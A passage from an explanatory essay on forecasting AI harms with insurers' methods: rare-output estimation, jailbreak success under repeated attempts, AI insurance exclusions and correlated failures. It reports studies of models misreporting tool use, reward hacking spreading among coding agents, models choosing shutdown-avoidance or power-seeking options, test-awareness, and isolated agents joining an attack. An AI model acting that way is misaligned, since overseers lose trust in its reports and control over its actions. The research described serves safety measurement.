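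The second objection is that a company can change a model's measured loss by changing its training or the format of the test. Larsen and colleagues give the extreme example of a model that never writes the letter Z. Its perplexity is infinite because it gives some real tokens a probability of zero, yet it could be extremely capable. In a subtler version, a model could give the right token a probability of one in a million instead of one half at only one position in a hundred. Its average loss would rise by 0.13 nats, for example from 0.70 to 0.83. Auditors who could inspect the training data and retrain the model might catch this, but Larsen and colleagues warn that it may be unclear what counts as cheating when a company has other reasons to change its methods.

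The third is that a cap on pretraining would push companies towards more reinforcement learning, which Kaplan says "may be a more dangerous path". Pachocki's September essay gives some support for this, saying that a model with generally good intentions can learn to bend its reasoning to reach very difficult goals if it is trained hard enough on them. But he also believes that better pretraining makes models harder to monitor. The disagreement is partly about which danger grows faster, and neither company's loss record is evidence on that question.

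Larsen and colleagues accept much of the criticism but still favour a limit. They think post-training alone could plausibly turn today's base models into a superhuman AI researcher. They also expect companies to keep finding better pretraining methods, which the companies could use as soon as a limit lapsed. They still think a partial slowdown would be worthwhile, and that later rules could cover post-training. Kaplan prefers to combine several measures, which oaoage lists as overall capability, the ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research. Two of these directly measure something people fear.

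### Whether anyone predicted the capabilities

When OpenAI published its chart, Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the dangers of AI, said that "not one soul upon the Earth" had predicted which capabilities would appear at which level of loss. Mowshowitz quotes him in his article.

It is a little unfair to outsiders if taken literally, because the axis is the loss on a private body of code, and nobody outside OpenAI had the values until November. People have also predicted capabilities in other ways. OpenAI forecast GPT-4's results on programming problems from computing power. *Establishing Task Scaling Laws via Compute-Efficient Model Ladders* (2024) predicted the scores of two larger models to within 2 percentage points on four of eight tests, with an average error of 6.9 points on the other four. *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues,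 2025) compared six ways of using inputs such as computing power and release date to forecast how well models would do as agents, which carry out tasks on their own.

All of these forecasts were about tests that already existed. Yudkowsky's remark is about the order in which new abilities would arrive as the loss fell, and on this the evidence supports him. OpenAI had years of private loss measurements and good reason to use them. Yet in September its chief scientist described the company's large training runs as experiments whose results sometimes surprise it, and in November he could not say what a further fall in loss would bring.

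His forecast gives a range for the loss, 0.68 to 0.70, but almost any impressive new ability would confirm it. Rushing and Gomez-Lavin found the same problem in the strong scaling hypothesis.

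## Forecasting harmful outputs from their own measured rates

A developer can forecast how many harmful answers a model will give by using fire insurers' method, which does not require the model's pretraining loss. The developer defines the harm, puts a sample of queries to the model, measures the fraction of answers that are harmful, and multiplies that fraction by the number of queries it expects.

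### Counting misbehaviour before release

The closest thing yet to an insurer's forecast comes from OpenAI. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) analysed about 1.3 million conversations between users and GPT-5-series models. To forecast how a new model would behave, they took conversations with an older one, cut each off after a user message, and had the new model write the next answer. Another model then checked the answers for 20 kinds of misbehaviour, such as prohibited sexual content or deceiving the user about tool use. The team used the share of bad answers as the forecast. After release, they ran the same checks on real conversations with the new model.

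Real conversations also make the test hard to recognise, which matters because a model that can tell it is being tested may behave differently. When the team asked GPT-5.2 whether a record came from a test or from ordinary use, it classified at least 98.9% of records from standard safety and ability tests as tests, but only 5.4% of real conversations.

Most forecasts for three models were within a factor of two to five of the real rate. The correlation between forecast and real rates was 0.91 on a logarithmic scale, though a forecaster who knew only which kinds of misbehaviour were common would also have scored well. A harder test was whether the simulation could beat the assumption that GPT-5.4 would misbehave as often as GPT-5.2. Its forecasts were closer to the real rate for 11 of the 20 kinds of misbehaviour, but no better on average. Where the real rate had changed by a factor of 1.5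 or more, they were closer for 8 of 11 kinds. An insurer whose customers have hardly changed would also find it hard to improve on a forecast that simply repeated last year's claims.

The worst forecast for GPT-5.4 was for "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had run a search. The forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000 answers, and the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. Williams and colleagues traced most of their large errors to differences between the simulated software and the real product. They estimate that without those differences, the largest error would have been about 2.5-fold.

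Outsiders can't use OpenAI's private records, so the team also tried WildChat, a public collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024. The average error rose from a factor of 1.75 to 2.44, which is still small enough to show roughly which kinds of misbehaviour are common.

Simply counting harmful outputs in a sample does not work for very rare harms. Williams and colleagues note that a catastrophic failure that happens once in 10 million conversations is unlikely to appear in a simulation of 1 million.

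### Why one answer per query is too little

Suppose a tester collects one answer from a model for each of 1,000 queries and finds none harmful. By the rule of three, up to 3 answers in 1,000 could still be harmful. The tester also can't tell whether every query has a one-in-a-million chance of a harmful answer, or whether one query has a 20% chance and happened to get a harmless answer.

Language models usually choose each token at random according to its probability, so the same query can produce a refusal on one run and a harmful answer on another. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) therefore measures a query's elicitation probability, the chance that one answer sampled from the model shows a specified behaviour. Testers can estimate it by sampling many answers to the same query. If the behaviour consists of writing one particular sentence, they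 can calculate the probability directly from the probabilities of the sentence's tokens. They can then assign a probability, say 0.0004, to a query that has so far produced only refusals, instead of just recording that the behaviour did not occur.

Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, showed how much harmful output testers can miss by checking only one answer to a request. They put 313 harmful requests to five models trained to refuse them. They first took one answer to each request, with the model choosing the most probable token at every step, and then sampled 10,000 answers to each at random.

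| Model | Requests answered harmfully the first time | Requests answered harmfully at least once in 10,000 samples |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

A request with an elicitation probability of 1 in 10,000 has a 63% chance of producing at least one harmful answer in 10,000 samples, so the 74% for Llama-3.1-8B doesn't mean that the model usually answers harmfully.

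A program judged the answers, and its mistakes add up over so many samples. If it wrongly called one harmless answer in 10,000 harmful, it would flag 63% of the requests even for a model that never gave a harmful answer. The program flagged 17.9% of requests for Olmo, so it can't have wrongly flagged more than about 2 in 100,000 of that model's answers. If it is no more error-prone with Llama's answers, false alarms account for at most 18 points of Llama's 74%.

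### Three ways to add up the risk

Jones and colleagues define three measures of the risk from n queries, each with its own elicitation probability:

- Worst-query risk is the highest elicitation probability among the n queries.
- Behaviour frequency is the share of queries whose elicitation probability exceeds a chosen threshold, such as 50%.
- Aggregate risk is the chance of at least one harmful answer if the model answers each query once. It equals 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ).

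Two imaginary sets of 1,000 queries show how far the measures can diverge.

| Measure | One query at 60%, the rest at zero | Every query at 0.2% |
|---|---|---|
| Worst-query risk | 60% | 0.2% |
| Behaviour frequency (threshold 50%) | 1 in 1,000 | 0 |
| Aggregate risk | 60% | 86% |
| Expected number of harmful answers | 0.6 | 2 |

A developer could deal with the first set by finding and fixing one query, but the second set produces more harm and has no single bad query to find. Jones and colleagues found in their own data that aggregate risk could be high even when no single query was likely to produce the behaviour. The last row, which is not one of their measures, is the closest to an insurer's expected claims.

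### Extending the tail

If a developer tests 1,000 queries and expects 100,000, the worst query in deployment will probably be worse than any in the test. Jones and colleagues estimate how much worse with what they call the Gumbel-tail method, an application of extreme value theory:

1. Measure the elicitation probability p of each test query.
2. Convert it to a score, ψ = −ln(−ln p). The score rises with p and spreads out very small probabilities, so that one in a million becomes −2.6, one in a thousand −1.9 and one half 0.4.
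3. Sort the scores. In a test of 1,000 queries, about one query in 1,000 reaches the highest score and about one in 100 reaches the tenth highest.
4. Write S for the share of queries that score above ψ, and fit the straight line ln S = aψ + b to the ten highest scores. The slope a is negative, because higher scores are rarer.
5. To forecast the worst of n queries, set S to 1/n and solve for the score: ψ = −(ln n + b)/a.
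6. Convert the score back into a probability, p = e^(−e^(−ψ)).

If the fitted line has a = −5.76 and b = −18.4, each tenfold increase in the number of queries raises the highest score by 0.4.

| Number of queries | Highest score | −ln p | Forecast for the worst query |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | −2.4 | 11.0 | 0.0016% |
| 1,000 | −2.0 | 7.4 | 0.06% |
| 10,000 | −1.6 | 5.0 | 0.7% |
| 100,000 | −1.2 | 3.3 | 3.6% |

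The first two rows lie within the test, and the last two are forecasts. In the test, the worst query produced the behaviour only about six times in 10,000 attempts, but among 100,000 queries the developer should expect one that produces it about once in 28 attempts.

The same line gives the behaviour frequency, which is the share of queries above the threshold. To estimate aggregate risk, Jones and colleagues draw elicitation probabilities at random, using the test results for ordinary queries and the line for the rarest ones. They then combine these probabilities using the formula above.

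A straight line means that the scores have an exponential tail, the case ξ = 0 in the formula for storm losses. Jones and colleagues give a reason to expect this, though not a proof. They compare searching through more queries for the worst one with training a model for longer, and suggest that −ln p for the worst query may fall as a power law, as loss does in training. This analogy with scaling laws suggested the shape of the curve, but the forecast does not use the average loss. If the behaviour is writing one particular sentence, −ln p is the model's loss on that sentence after that query, so the method extrapolates a loss measured on the harm itself.

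### How accurate the forecasts were

In the main experiments, Jones and colleagues tried to forecast when models would reveal harmful information about 19 chemical and biological topics. They had a model write 100,000 queries on each topic and split them into test sets of 100 to 1,000 queries and "deployments" of 10,000 to 90,000. They tested two Claude models and their base models. Most experiments measured the probability of a specific harmful sentence or its key word, because sampling thousands of full answers would have taken too much compute.

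They compared the method with a log-normal fit, which draws a bell curve through all the scores, so ordinary queries determine the forecast for extreme ones. The table gives average errors in powers of ten, so an error of 1 means the forecast was wrong by a factor of ten.

| Forecast | Gumbel-tail method | Log-normal fit |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful information: worst-query risk | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Harmful information: behaviour frequency | 0.8 | 3.7 |
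| Harmful information: aggregate risk | 1.3 | 2.5 |
| Misaligned choices: worst-query risk | 0.06 | 0.12 |
| Misaligned choices: behaviour frequency | 1.05 | 4.1 |

Forecasts of worst-query risk for harmful information were within a factor of ten of the truth 72% of the time. If that figure and the average error of 1.7 powers of ten cover the same forecasts, the other 28% must have been wrong by at least 3.5 powers of ten on average. Most of the probabilities were tiny, so even such errors were small in absolute terms, below 0.02 on average. The average error fell by about 0.7 powers of ten as the test grew from 100 to 1,000 queries, while the log-normal fit hardly improved.

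For safety, the direction of an error matters as well as its size. The Gumbel-tail method underestimated the risk from the worst query 34% of the time, and the log-normal fit did so 72% of the time. The log-normal fit did worst on behaviour frequency, because a moderate error in a rare query's score produces a very large error in the estimate of how rare such queries are.

A smaller experiment tested something closer to real harm. The team sampled at least 100 full answers to each of 10,000 queries to Claude 3.5 Haiku and counted those that contained the key word. They looked only at cases in which no test query had an elicitation probability above 50%. When a deployment query exceeded 50%, the forecast had predicted it 75% of the time.

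The experiments on misaligned choices involved no hostile users. Jones and colleagues generated about 100,000 system prompts, the instructions with which a business sets up a model, for example as a sales or medical assistant. Under these instructions, Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered two-option questions in which one option meant seeking power, avoiding shutdown or copying itself elsewhere. Each system prompt counted as a query, and its elicitation probability was the chance that the model chose that option. Forecasts of the highest elicitation probability were off by 0.05 on average, compared with 0.12 for the log-normal fit. Developers most need a forecast for questions where no system prompt in the test made the bad option more likely than the other, and there the errors were 0.14 and 0.18, a smaller advantage. Jones and colleagues also warn that a model's choices on such questions may not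 match what it does in open-ended work.

### Measuring very small probabilities

Sampling answers until a rare one appears is expensive. To estimate a probability of 1 in 10,000 with a relative error of 10%, a tester needs about a million answers to a single query. Angell and colleagues use importance sampling instead. They draw answers from an altered copy of the model that is more willing to answer harmfully, then correct for the alteration by weighting each answer:

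estimate = average of (probability under the original ÷ probability under the copy), counting harmless answers as zero

Suppose the original model gives a certain harmful answer with probability 0.0001 and the copy gives it with probability 0.2. Of 500 answers from the copy, about 100 will be harmful. Each harmful answer has a weight of 0.0001/0.2, or 0.0005, so the weights add up to about 0.05. Dividing by 500 gives 0.0001, the original model's probability. With 500 answers from the original, the tester would have had a 5% chance of seeing the harmful answer.

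The copy has to produce the same kinds of harmful answers as the original. If it rarely produces one that the original does, the estimate will usually be too low, and occasionally far too high when that answer turns up with a huge weight. Angell and colleagues therefore search for the version of the copy that gives the most stable estimates. Their results matched those of direct sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer answers. The method needs access to a model's parameters, which outsiders don't have for most commercial models.

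Other methods reach a rare event in stages. Suppose one prompt in ten produces an answer longer than some limit, one in ten of those exceeds a higher limit, and so on. After four stages, the tester has estimated a probability of 1 in 10,000 without measuring anything rarer than 1 in 10. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) uses this idea to estimate how often models produce extremely long or repetitive answers, in some cases with as few as 200 answers. *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) applies a similar idea within a single answer. The method samples only from the original model, but keeps shifting effort towards half-written answers that seem more likely to end in the rare event.

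These estimates can fail without warning. Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, compared methods on small models for events with probabilities between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in a billion. Some methods often found no input that triggered the event and estimated its probability as zero, while another tended to overestimate. Parulekar and Liu argue that the choice of method should depend on how harmful each kind of error would be, and that someone checking for catastrophic risks may prefer the one that tends to overestimate.

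### Rewording and repeated attempts

An elicitation probability applies only to one exact wording of a request. Angell and colleagues had another model write 25 paraphrases of each of 309 requests, without trying to trick the models under test. The probability of a harmful answer often changed by several orders of magnitude. In one case it rose from about 5 in a trillion for the original wording to 1.5 in a thousand for the worst paraphrase. The risk of a harmful answer to a request therefore depends on which wordings one counts, just as Alfred's probability of having paid at the rodeo depends on which group one counts him in.

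A developer can average over wordings if it knows how people phrase their queries. Let F be the share of test queries with an elicitation probability below some threshold. If new queries come independently from the same source, the chance that at least one of n will exceed the threshold is 1 − Fⁿ. With F = 99.9% and 1,000 new queries, that chance is 63%. Angell and colleagues estimated F from 30% of their 7,725 paraphrases, and the formula gave reliable predictions for the other 70%.

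This was a fairly easy test. They split the paraphrases at random, so almost every request must have had wordings in each part, and the "unseen" queries were new wordings of familiar requests. The formula also can't predict a probability higher than any in the test, whereas the Gumbel-tail method is designed to do so. The two approaches complement each other, since importance sampling could be used instead of the single harmful sentence that Jones and colleagues mostly relied on.

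People can also ask the same thing many times. In *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026) use 100 attempts per request to forecast the share of harmful requests that an attacker would get answered within 1,000 attempts. They assume that the chance of success varies between requests according to a beta distribution, the same family used earlier as a prior belief about failure rates. The share of requests still unanswered after N attempts then falls roughly as N^(−α), where α is estimated from the data.

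Suppose 40% of requests have resisted 100 attempts and α is 0.4. After 1,000 attempts, 40% × 10^(−0.4), or about 16%, will still be resisting. If all requests had the same chance of success, the figure would be 0.4 to the tenth power, or about 0.01%, so ignoring the differences between requests would make the model look almost certain to fail on every one. Feng and colleagues' forecasts were off by 1.66 percentage points on average, compared with 12.04 for a simpler method. They also found that one method of attack can succeed more often than another on the first attempt but less often after 15, so a ranking based on single attempts can be wrong.

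### When the line is wrong

*Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (Schwarzer and Niekum, 2026) examines the assumptions behind the Gumbel-tail method. The tail has to stay straight as far as the forecast reaches, and the test has to include the kinds of query that will score highest in deployment. If a small test misses a rare but dangerous kind, the line describes only the other queries.

They tested the method on real WildChat prompts marked as toxic in the metadata, trying to forecast the highest probability that a reply would begin with an offensive word. For all eleven models, the forecast was too low at some deployment sizes. At each model's worst size, the true maximum was typically between 5 and 246 times the forecast. Larger models were not consistently easier or harder to forecast.

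The test was harsh in some ways, since it used only 44 prompts for each forecast, fewer than Jones and colleagues ever did, and took the factors from the deployment size that was worst for each model. Schwarzer and Niekum found that forecasts were more often too high with 5,000 prompts and other measures, such as reply length, apparently because those scores approach a ceiling. They also showed that fitting a line to only ten points tends to make forecasts too high even when the tail is perfectly straight. That may be why Jones and colleagues underestimated the worst query only 34% of the time. A developer can't count on this bias as a safety margin, because a missing kind of query makes forecasts too low, and that error can be much larger.

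Schwarzer and Niekum propose changing the model instead of the forecasting method. They train the model so that a line fitted to its results on a small test correctly predicts its worst results on a larger set. On two artificial tasks, this cut the squared error of the forecast by factors of 14 and about 60 and also made the worst failures less likely. But in their first attempts with real prompts, the training produced models that answered ordinary questions mostly with asterisks. They also warn that a model trained against a risk score may learn to lower the score without becoming safer.

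### The insurer's conditions

An insurer uses a record of claims from houses like the ones it will insure. Jones and colleagues similarly assume that test and deployment queries come from the same source. Eshra and colleagues found that how likely a model was to show a given behaviour varied substantially with the source of the prompts, and they say their figures do not estimate how often the behaviour happens in real use. OpenAI's simulation comes closest to matching test queries to deployment, because it uses recent conversations. But it leaves out business accounts, outside software that uses the models, and conversations with attached files, so its rates cover only part of the company's exposure.

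The rate also has to stay the same for these forecasts to hold. They all concern a fixed model facing people who don't change their methods in response to its answers. Williams and colleagues found that, even without such adaptation, the rate of a typical kind of misbehaviour varied more during one model's life than between successive models. This may be partly because the company adjusts its instructions to a model after release.

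The arithmetic also assumes that queries are independent. Angell and colleagues give the example of a million queries a day, each with a one-in-a-million chance of a harmful answer, for an average of one harmful answer a day. If the queries are independent, a day with five or more harmful answers comes about once in nine months. Suppose instead that all the harm comes from one wording that spreads online one day in a hundred and produces about a hundred harmful answers that day. The average is still one a day, but the other 99 days have none. Testing on a random sample of queries hides such clusters because it separates queries that arrived together.

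How far the forecast extrapolates also matters. Jones and colleagues checked forecasts for deployments up to 900 times as large as the test. They think the method could extend to billions of queries, which would need only slightly more extrapolation on their graph. In the example above, the line would give a worst-query risk of 51% for a billion queries. That forecast assumes that the tail stays straight over six further powers of ten, but they tested it over fewer than three. An insurer would be extrapolating as far if it used thirty years of storm records to estimate the size of a storm expected once every thirty million years.

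Finally, someone has to specify a harm before its rate can be measured. A search for one harmful sentence misses every other way of giving the same information, and a count of prohibited content misses any misbehaviour that is not on the list. Calculator hacking was not on OpenAI's list when it first appeared, in GPT-5.1. Williams and colleagues later ran an automated search for new kinds of misbehaviour over simulated conversations with that model, and it would have found the problem before release. This result is encouraging, but it covers only one fairly common behaviour, which they already knew about when they ran the search.

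## Misuse and accidents in deployed systems, and what insurers do about them

OpenAI's simulation forecast how often a model would give a bad answer, but insurers pay for the damage that results. If a model explains how to break into a company's network, the cost depends on whether the person asking meant to break in, whether the explanation worked, and what the network controlled.

### From a harmful answer to a loss

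For one kind of misuse, the expected harm in a year is

attempts × chance that the model helps × chance that the help leads to damage × average damage

Each chance assumes that the earlier steps have happened, and the average covers only the cases that cause some damage. Damage that the attacker would have caused anyway, with a search engine or another model, does not count. The formula also works for accidents if ordinary uses replace attempts and errors replace help. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of Air Canada's chatbot, which in 2022 invented a refund policy that the airline later had to honour.

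The second factor has the best data, because testers can query a model as often as they like. Attempts are harder to count. A developer can see the requests on its own service but has to guess the intentions behind them, and nobody keeps a central record of what people ask the models they have downloaded.

The third factor has hardly any data. In 2025, Anthropic reportedly caught Chinese state-backed attackers using Claude against dozens of targets, with the model doing 80% to 90% of the tactical work. One detected campaign doesn't show how many others failed or went unnoticed.

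Trout and colleagues suggest estimating the average damage from losses that did not involve AI. A chatbot that reproduces copyrighted text creates much the same legal cost as an employee who does so. Nobody has a comparable record for the worst cases, such as a pandemic that someone starts with a model's help.

As a hypothetical example, suppose a developer has measured the second factor to within a factor of two and knows the others only roughly.

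| Factor | Low | High |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts per year | 100 | 10,000 |
| Chance that the model helps | 0.05% | 0.2% |
| Chance that the help leads to damage | 0.1% | 10% |
| Average damage | $1 million | $1 billion |

Multiplying the low figures gives an expected harm of $50 a year, and multiplying the high ones gives $2 billion. The four factors are unlikely to all be at the same extreme. If each range has a 90% chance of containing the true value, the factors are independent, and their logarithms follow bell curves, then the 90% range for the product is about $2,600 to $38 million. Measuring the model's behaviour perfectly would narrow this range only slightly, to between $2,700 and $36 million.

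The middle of the range is about $320,000, but the average is about $22 million because a few of the possible values are enormous. An insurer would have to charge for the average, which depends mostly on the values it knows least about.

### Attackers who change their methods

Attackers move to easier targets when others improve their defences, so a rate fitted to their past behaviour can become inaccurate even if the model stays the same. Fire risk does not shift in this way, because installing sprinklers in one house does not make a fire next door more likely.

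Suppose attackers use two methods equally often to get forbidden help from a model. One works 10% of the time and the other 2%, so the developer's records show a success rate of 6%. Once attackers learn which method works better, they all use it and the rate rises to 10%. The developer then fixes that weakness, cutting the method's success rate to 1%. If attackers still used both methods equally, the overall rate would be 1.5%, but they switch to the other method and succeed 2% of the time. Some also start looking for a third method, on which the developer has no data.

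The number of attempts changes too, because success attracts imitators. Suppose that in half of all months attackers make 1,000 attempts and 2% succeed, and in the other half they make 10,000 and 10% succeed. The average is 510 successes a month, but multiplying the average number of attempts by the average success rate gives only 330. Forecasters therefore have to estimate the four factors in the formula jointly, because multiplying separate averages will usually give too low a figure when attackers concentrate on what works.

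Insurance can encourage attacks. Trout and colleagues cite research finding that insurance against ransomware, software that locks a victim's files until they pay, has made the crime more profitable. They expect that insurers will always struggle to price or control criminal misuse of AI.

Defenders also adapt. With help from Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, Mozilla fixed 423 security bugs in its Firefox browser in April 2026, compared with 258 in all of 2025. A more capable model may therefore raise the chance that an attacker gets useful help while lowering the chance that this help leads to damage.

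### Terrorism cover after September 2001

Insurers have faced deliberate attackers before. Until September 2001, they covered terrorism in many ordinary American property policies without charging properly for it. After the attacks, they began to exclude it. Large construction projects stopped because borrowers could no longer get the coverage their banks required. Airlines also had trouble getting the insurance they needed to fly.

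Trout and colleagues put the cost of the attacks at about $150 billion in 2026 dollars, including $14 billion for lost lives and $42 billion for property. Much of the rest came from frightened consumers changing their behaviour. The size of a loss can therefore depend on how people react to it, which a record of damaged buildings would not show. It was also difficult to decide whether the attacks on the two towers were one event or two, and billions of dollars depended on the answer.

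In 2002 the US government created a programme that pays part of insurers' losses from a large terrorist attack. Insurers still could not predict attacks, but they started to offer cover again because the programme limited how much an attack could cost them.

Trout and colleagues describe the programme as a straight subsidy and cite evidence that it has created moral hazard, meaning that people take less care when someone else bears the loss.

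### Cyber insurance

Insurers that cover hacking and data theft also face attackers who adapt, but they have stayed in the market without a government programme like the one for terrorism. They exclude some of the worst events, such as attacks by states and the failure of critical infrastructure. They limit what they pay on each policy and pass about half of their premiums to reinsurers. Many require basic precautions, such as a second proof of identity at login. They can also change their prices at each renewal, and premiums rose abruptly after ransomware attacks surged in 2020 and 2021.

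These measures keep insurers in business but leave most of the risk with their customers. According to Trout and colleagues, companies with cyber insurance recover only 28% of their losses in an average breach, and insurance covers between 1% and 10% of cyber losses across the economy. They also put worldwide premiums at $16 billion and total losses in the tens of trillions, which would make the covered share less than 0.2%. These estimates conflict, which suggests that nobody knows the total well even after decades of cyber insurance.

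Insurers differ widely in their loss ratios, the share of premiums they pay out in claims. Among large American cyber insurers, the 25% with the lowest loss ratios have had ratios 29% below the market's on average. The gap between the best and worst 25% grew from 53 percentage points in 2019 to 74 in 2020, when ransomware was surging. Trout and colleagues take this as a sign that choosing customers carefully and making them improve their security reduces claims. Sorting any group of insurers by their results would produce some gap by luck alone, but specialist insurers that help customers with security report similarly low claims.

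A survey of German businesses supports the same conclusion. Over four years, cyber losses rose by about 70% among insured companies and by 250% across the economy. But companies that buy insurance may have been more careful to begin with.

### One model, many customers

Even without an attacker, accidents may not be independent. Trout and colleagues report that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google supply more than 80% of the models that businesses build on. In 2025 an OpenAI update made GPT-4o excessively flattering, and the company withdrew it about a week later. Until then, the fault affected otherwise unconnected users. A single company can have the same problem on a smaller scale. *Arising Out of AI?* (Lyons, 2026) gives the example of a badly adjusted AI camera on a production line, which could pass thousands of defective products before anyone noticed and lead to thousands of identical claims.

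Suppose an insurer covers 9,000 businesses, divided equally among three model suppliers. Each supplier has a 1% chance a year of a fault that causes a claim from every one of its customers. Claims would average 90 a year, but about 97% of years would have none and the others would have at least 3,000. If the businesses failed independently, the count would usually be within about 20 of the average. Adding more customers of the same suppliers would not make the count more predictable, because the insurer would still have only three independent risks.

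Real faults are rarely so complete. Suppliers offer several models with different weaknesses and repair faults quickly, and some customers keep another supplier's model in reserve. A reserve model helps during an outage, but much less when the main model gives wrong answers that look normal.

Courts can also create a common shock. One ruling that makes companies responsible for their chatbots' advice would raise the expected cost of every policy covering such advice.

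### When agents copy one another

AI agents increasingly see one another's work. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with 20,111 agents that tested whether cheating spreads among them. The agents wrote programs that had to pass a set of tests, one of which was faulty. An honest agent could submit correct code that failed the faulty test, or report the fault. The instructions forbade writing code just to pass the faulty test.

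In the first experiment, 7% of agents cheated when working alone. Among agents that saw a record of a teammate's successful cheat, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work. Rejecting the cheats was only a partial remedy. In one experiment, an AI reviewer approved just 1 of 172 cheats. Yet of the 172 agents that saw a cheat, nearly always labeled as rejected, 59 still cheated.

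Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents, in which each agent could see the previous work of six neighbours. One agent in each network had instructions to cheat in every round. Of the agents with at least one cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the others. Where honest agents gave no warnings, the share of agents that cheated rose from 11% to 30% in three rounds. Warnings held it to 12%.

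Testing agents separately would have missed most of this. In another experiment, only 2 of 159 agents in teams of 256 cheated when they had no earlier work to look at. At that rate, two or three agents would cheat in a network with about 190 agents free to choose, compared with more than fifty at a rate of 30%.

The results do not show how often agents cheat in ordinary use. Vaid planted the first cheat in most experiments, and all the networks used the same OpenAI model. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw that a teammate had cheated successfully. None of the agents in the networks cheated when they moved on to a second problem. But the experiments show that agents' failures can depend on one another as well as on a shared fault.

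Something similar has happened outside such experiments. UNDEF's *Investigación sobre el incidente de piratería informática de OpenAI/Hugging Face* reports that METR and Redwood Research found, in an August 2026 investigation, that about 700 of some 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had joined one attack.

### What incident databases count

Without a claims record, forecasters often turn to lists of AI incidents. The best known, the AI Incident Database, relies on volunteers and press reports. An insurer could not calculate an incident rate from it, because it does not record how many times people used AI without an incident. It also rarely gives the cost of an incident.

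Trout and colleagues tried to fill the first gap. They built an incident index from the database, lawsuits, and misuse figures that OpenAI and Anthropic publish, such as the number of banned accounts. They compared it with a usage index based on numbers of users and messages, the volume of text that models process, and business spending. Both indices start at 1 in 2023. By 2025 the incident index had risen to 3.77 and the usage index to 19.26, so incidents per unit of usage had apparently fallen by about 80%.

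The ratio still fell when any one source was left out, to between 11% and 31% of its 2023 level in 2025. But if the share of incidents reported had dropped to about a fifth of its earlier level, the ratio would have fallen this much with no change in the true rate. Trout and colleagues suspect that the press covers a shrinking share of incidents as AI becomes routine. The analysis comes from the lead author's employer, the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, which has a commercial interest in making AI insurable.

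Other sources have different biases. A company that spends more on detecting misuse will find more of it, even if its users behave no worse. Trout and colleagues left out the links OpenAI removed in bulk when it dropped a feature for sharing conversations in 2024, because those removals would have made up more than 80% of its recorded actions that year. In the only comparison that uses one company's figures for both incidents and usage, OpenAI's reports and moderation actions per ChatGPT message fell by 12.5% between 2024 and 2025, a much smaller improvement than the other comparisons show.

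The index also mixes actual harm with attempts that a company stopped and accusations that no court has tested. Since both indices start at 1, their ratio does not show whether the original rate was one incident per thousand uses or one per billion. Losses can also rise while the rate falls, if the average incident becomes more expensive. Trout and colleagues contrast the refund policy that Air Canada's chatbot invented with later lawsuits over deaths, each of which could cost millions of dollars.

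### How insurers have excluded AI

For several years, ordinary business policies covered many losses from AI because they did not exclude them. Lyons calls this "silent AI", after the "silent cyber" cover that insurers had discovered in their property and liability policies twenty years earlier. Trout and colleagues report that such policies accounted for more than 90% of insurers' exposure to AI agents as of March 2026.

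In January 2026 the Insurance Services Office, whose method of pricing wind damage many insurers had used before Hurricane Andrew, introduced optional exclusions for general liability policies. Jergler (2026), in *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent*, describes three:

- CG 40 47 excludes injury to people, damage to property, and "personal and advertising injury", which includes defamation.
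- CG 40 48 excludes only personal and advertising injury.
- CG 35 08 excludes injury and damage under the part of a policy that covers a company's products and completed work.

All three concern losses that arise from generative AI. Big I's *Verisk to Roll Out New General Liability Exclusions for Generative AI Exposures* quotes the definition, which covers any machine-based system trained on data "with the ability to create content or responses". A program that drafts advertisements and an agent that moves money would both qualify, although their risks are very different.

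Several insurers, including W. R. Berkley and Cincinnati Financial, filed exclusions of their own. According to Trout and colleagues, state regulators had approved more than 80% of such forms. Insurers may not use every form they file, and in July the lawyer Alana McMullin told Jergler that nobody would know how widely insurers were using the exclusions until customers renewed their policies. In August, *The AI clause that may already be on your contractor client's policy* (Rosanes, 2026) reported 2,369 records of exclusions in force. A month later, *ISO's generative AI exclusion is already on thousands of CGL policies* (Rosanes, 2026) reported that thousands of policies carried the standard exclusion. Neither count gives the share of policies that exclude AI.

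Erin Kenneally said in *AI Exclusions Are Spreading* (Hinton, 2026) that insurers were excluding AI from policies faster than they were adding coverage for it. Her company aims to supply insurers with evidence for pricing AI, so she has a commercial interest in this claim, but the other reports are consistent with it.

An insurer may exclude a risk only because it never charged for it, so an exclusion does not show that the risk is impossible to forecast. Lyons thinks the exclusions are a rational response to uncertainty, since the losses could accumulate quickly and insurers have little claims history to model.

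### Dedicated AI policies

A few specialist insurers now sell cover for AI. Some add it to an existing policy, often with a reduced payout limit. Others sell separate policies for invented information, leaked data, copyright infringement and reputational damage. Trout and colleagues put the current maximum cover at $50 million and estimate that the largest businesses will need ten to a hundred times as much.

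To avoid a common shock, insurers can exclude failures of the underlying model and cover only what the insured company built on top of it. This exclusion is difficult to enforce. If the company's chatbot gives a customer false information, the cause may be the model, the company's instructions to it, or an outdated document it retrieved. The insurer would need detailed logs to identify the cause.

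Insurers usually estimate how much a customer has at risk from its size or revenue. Trout and colleagues propose basing the price on how much the customer uses AI:

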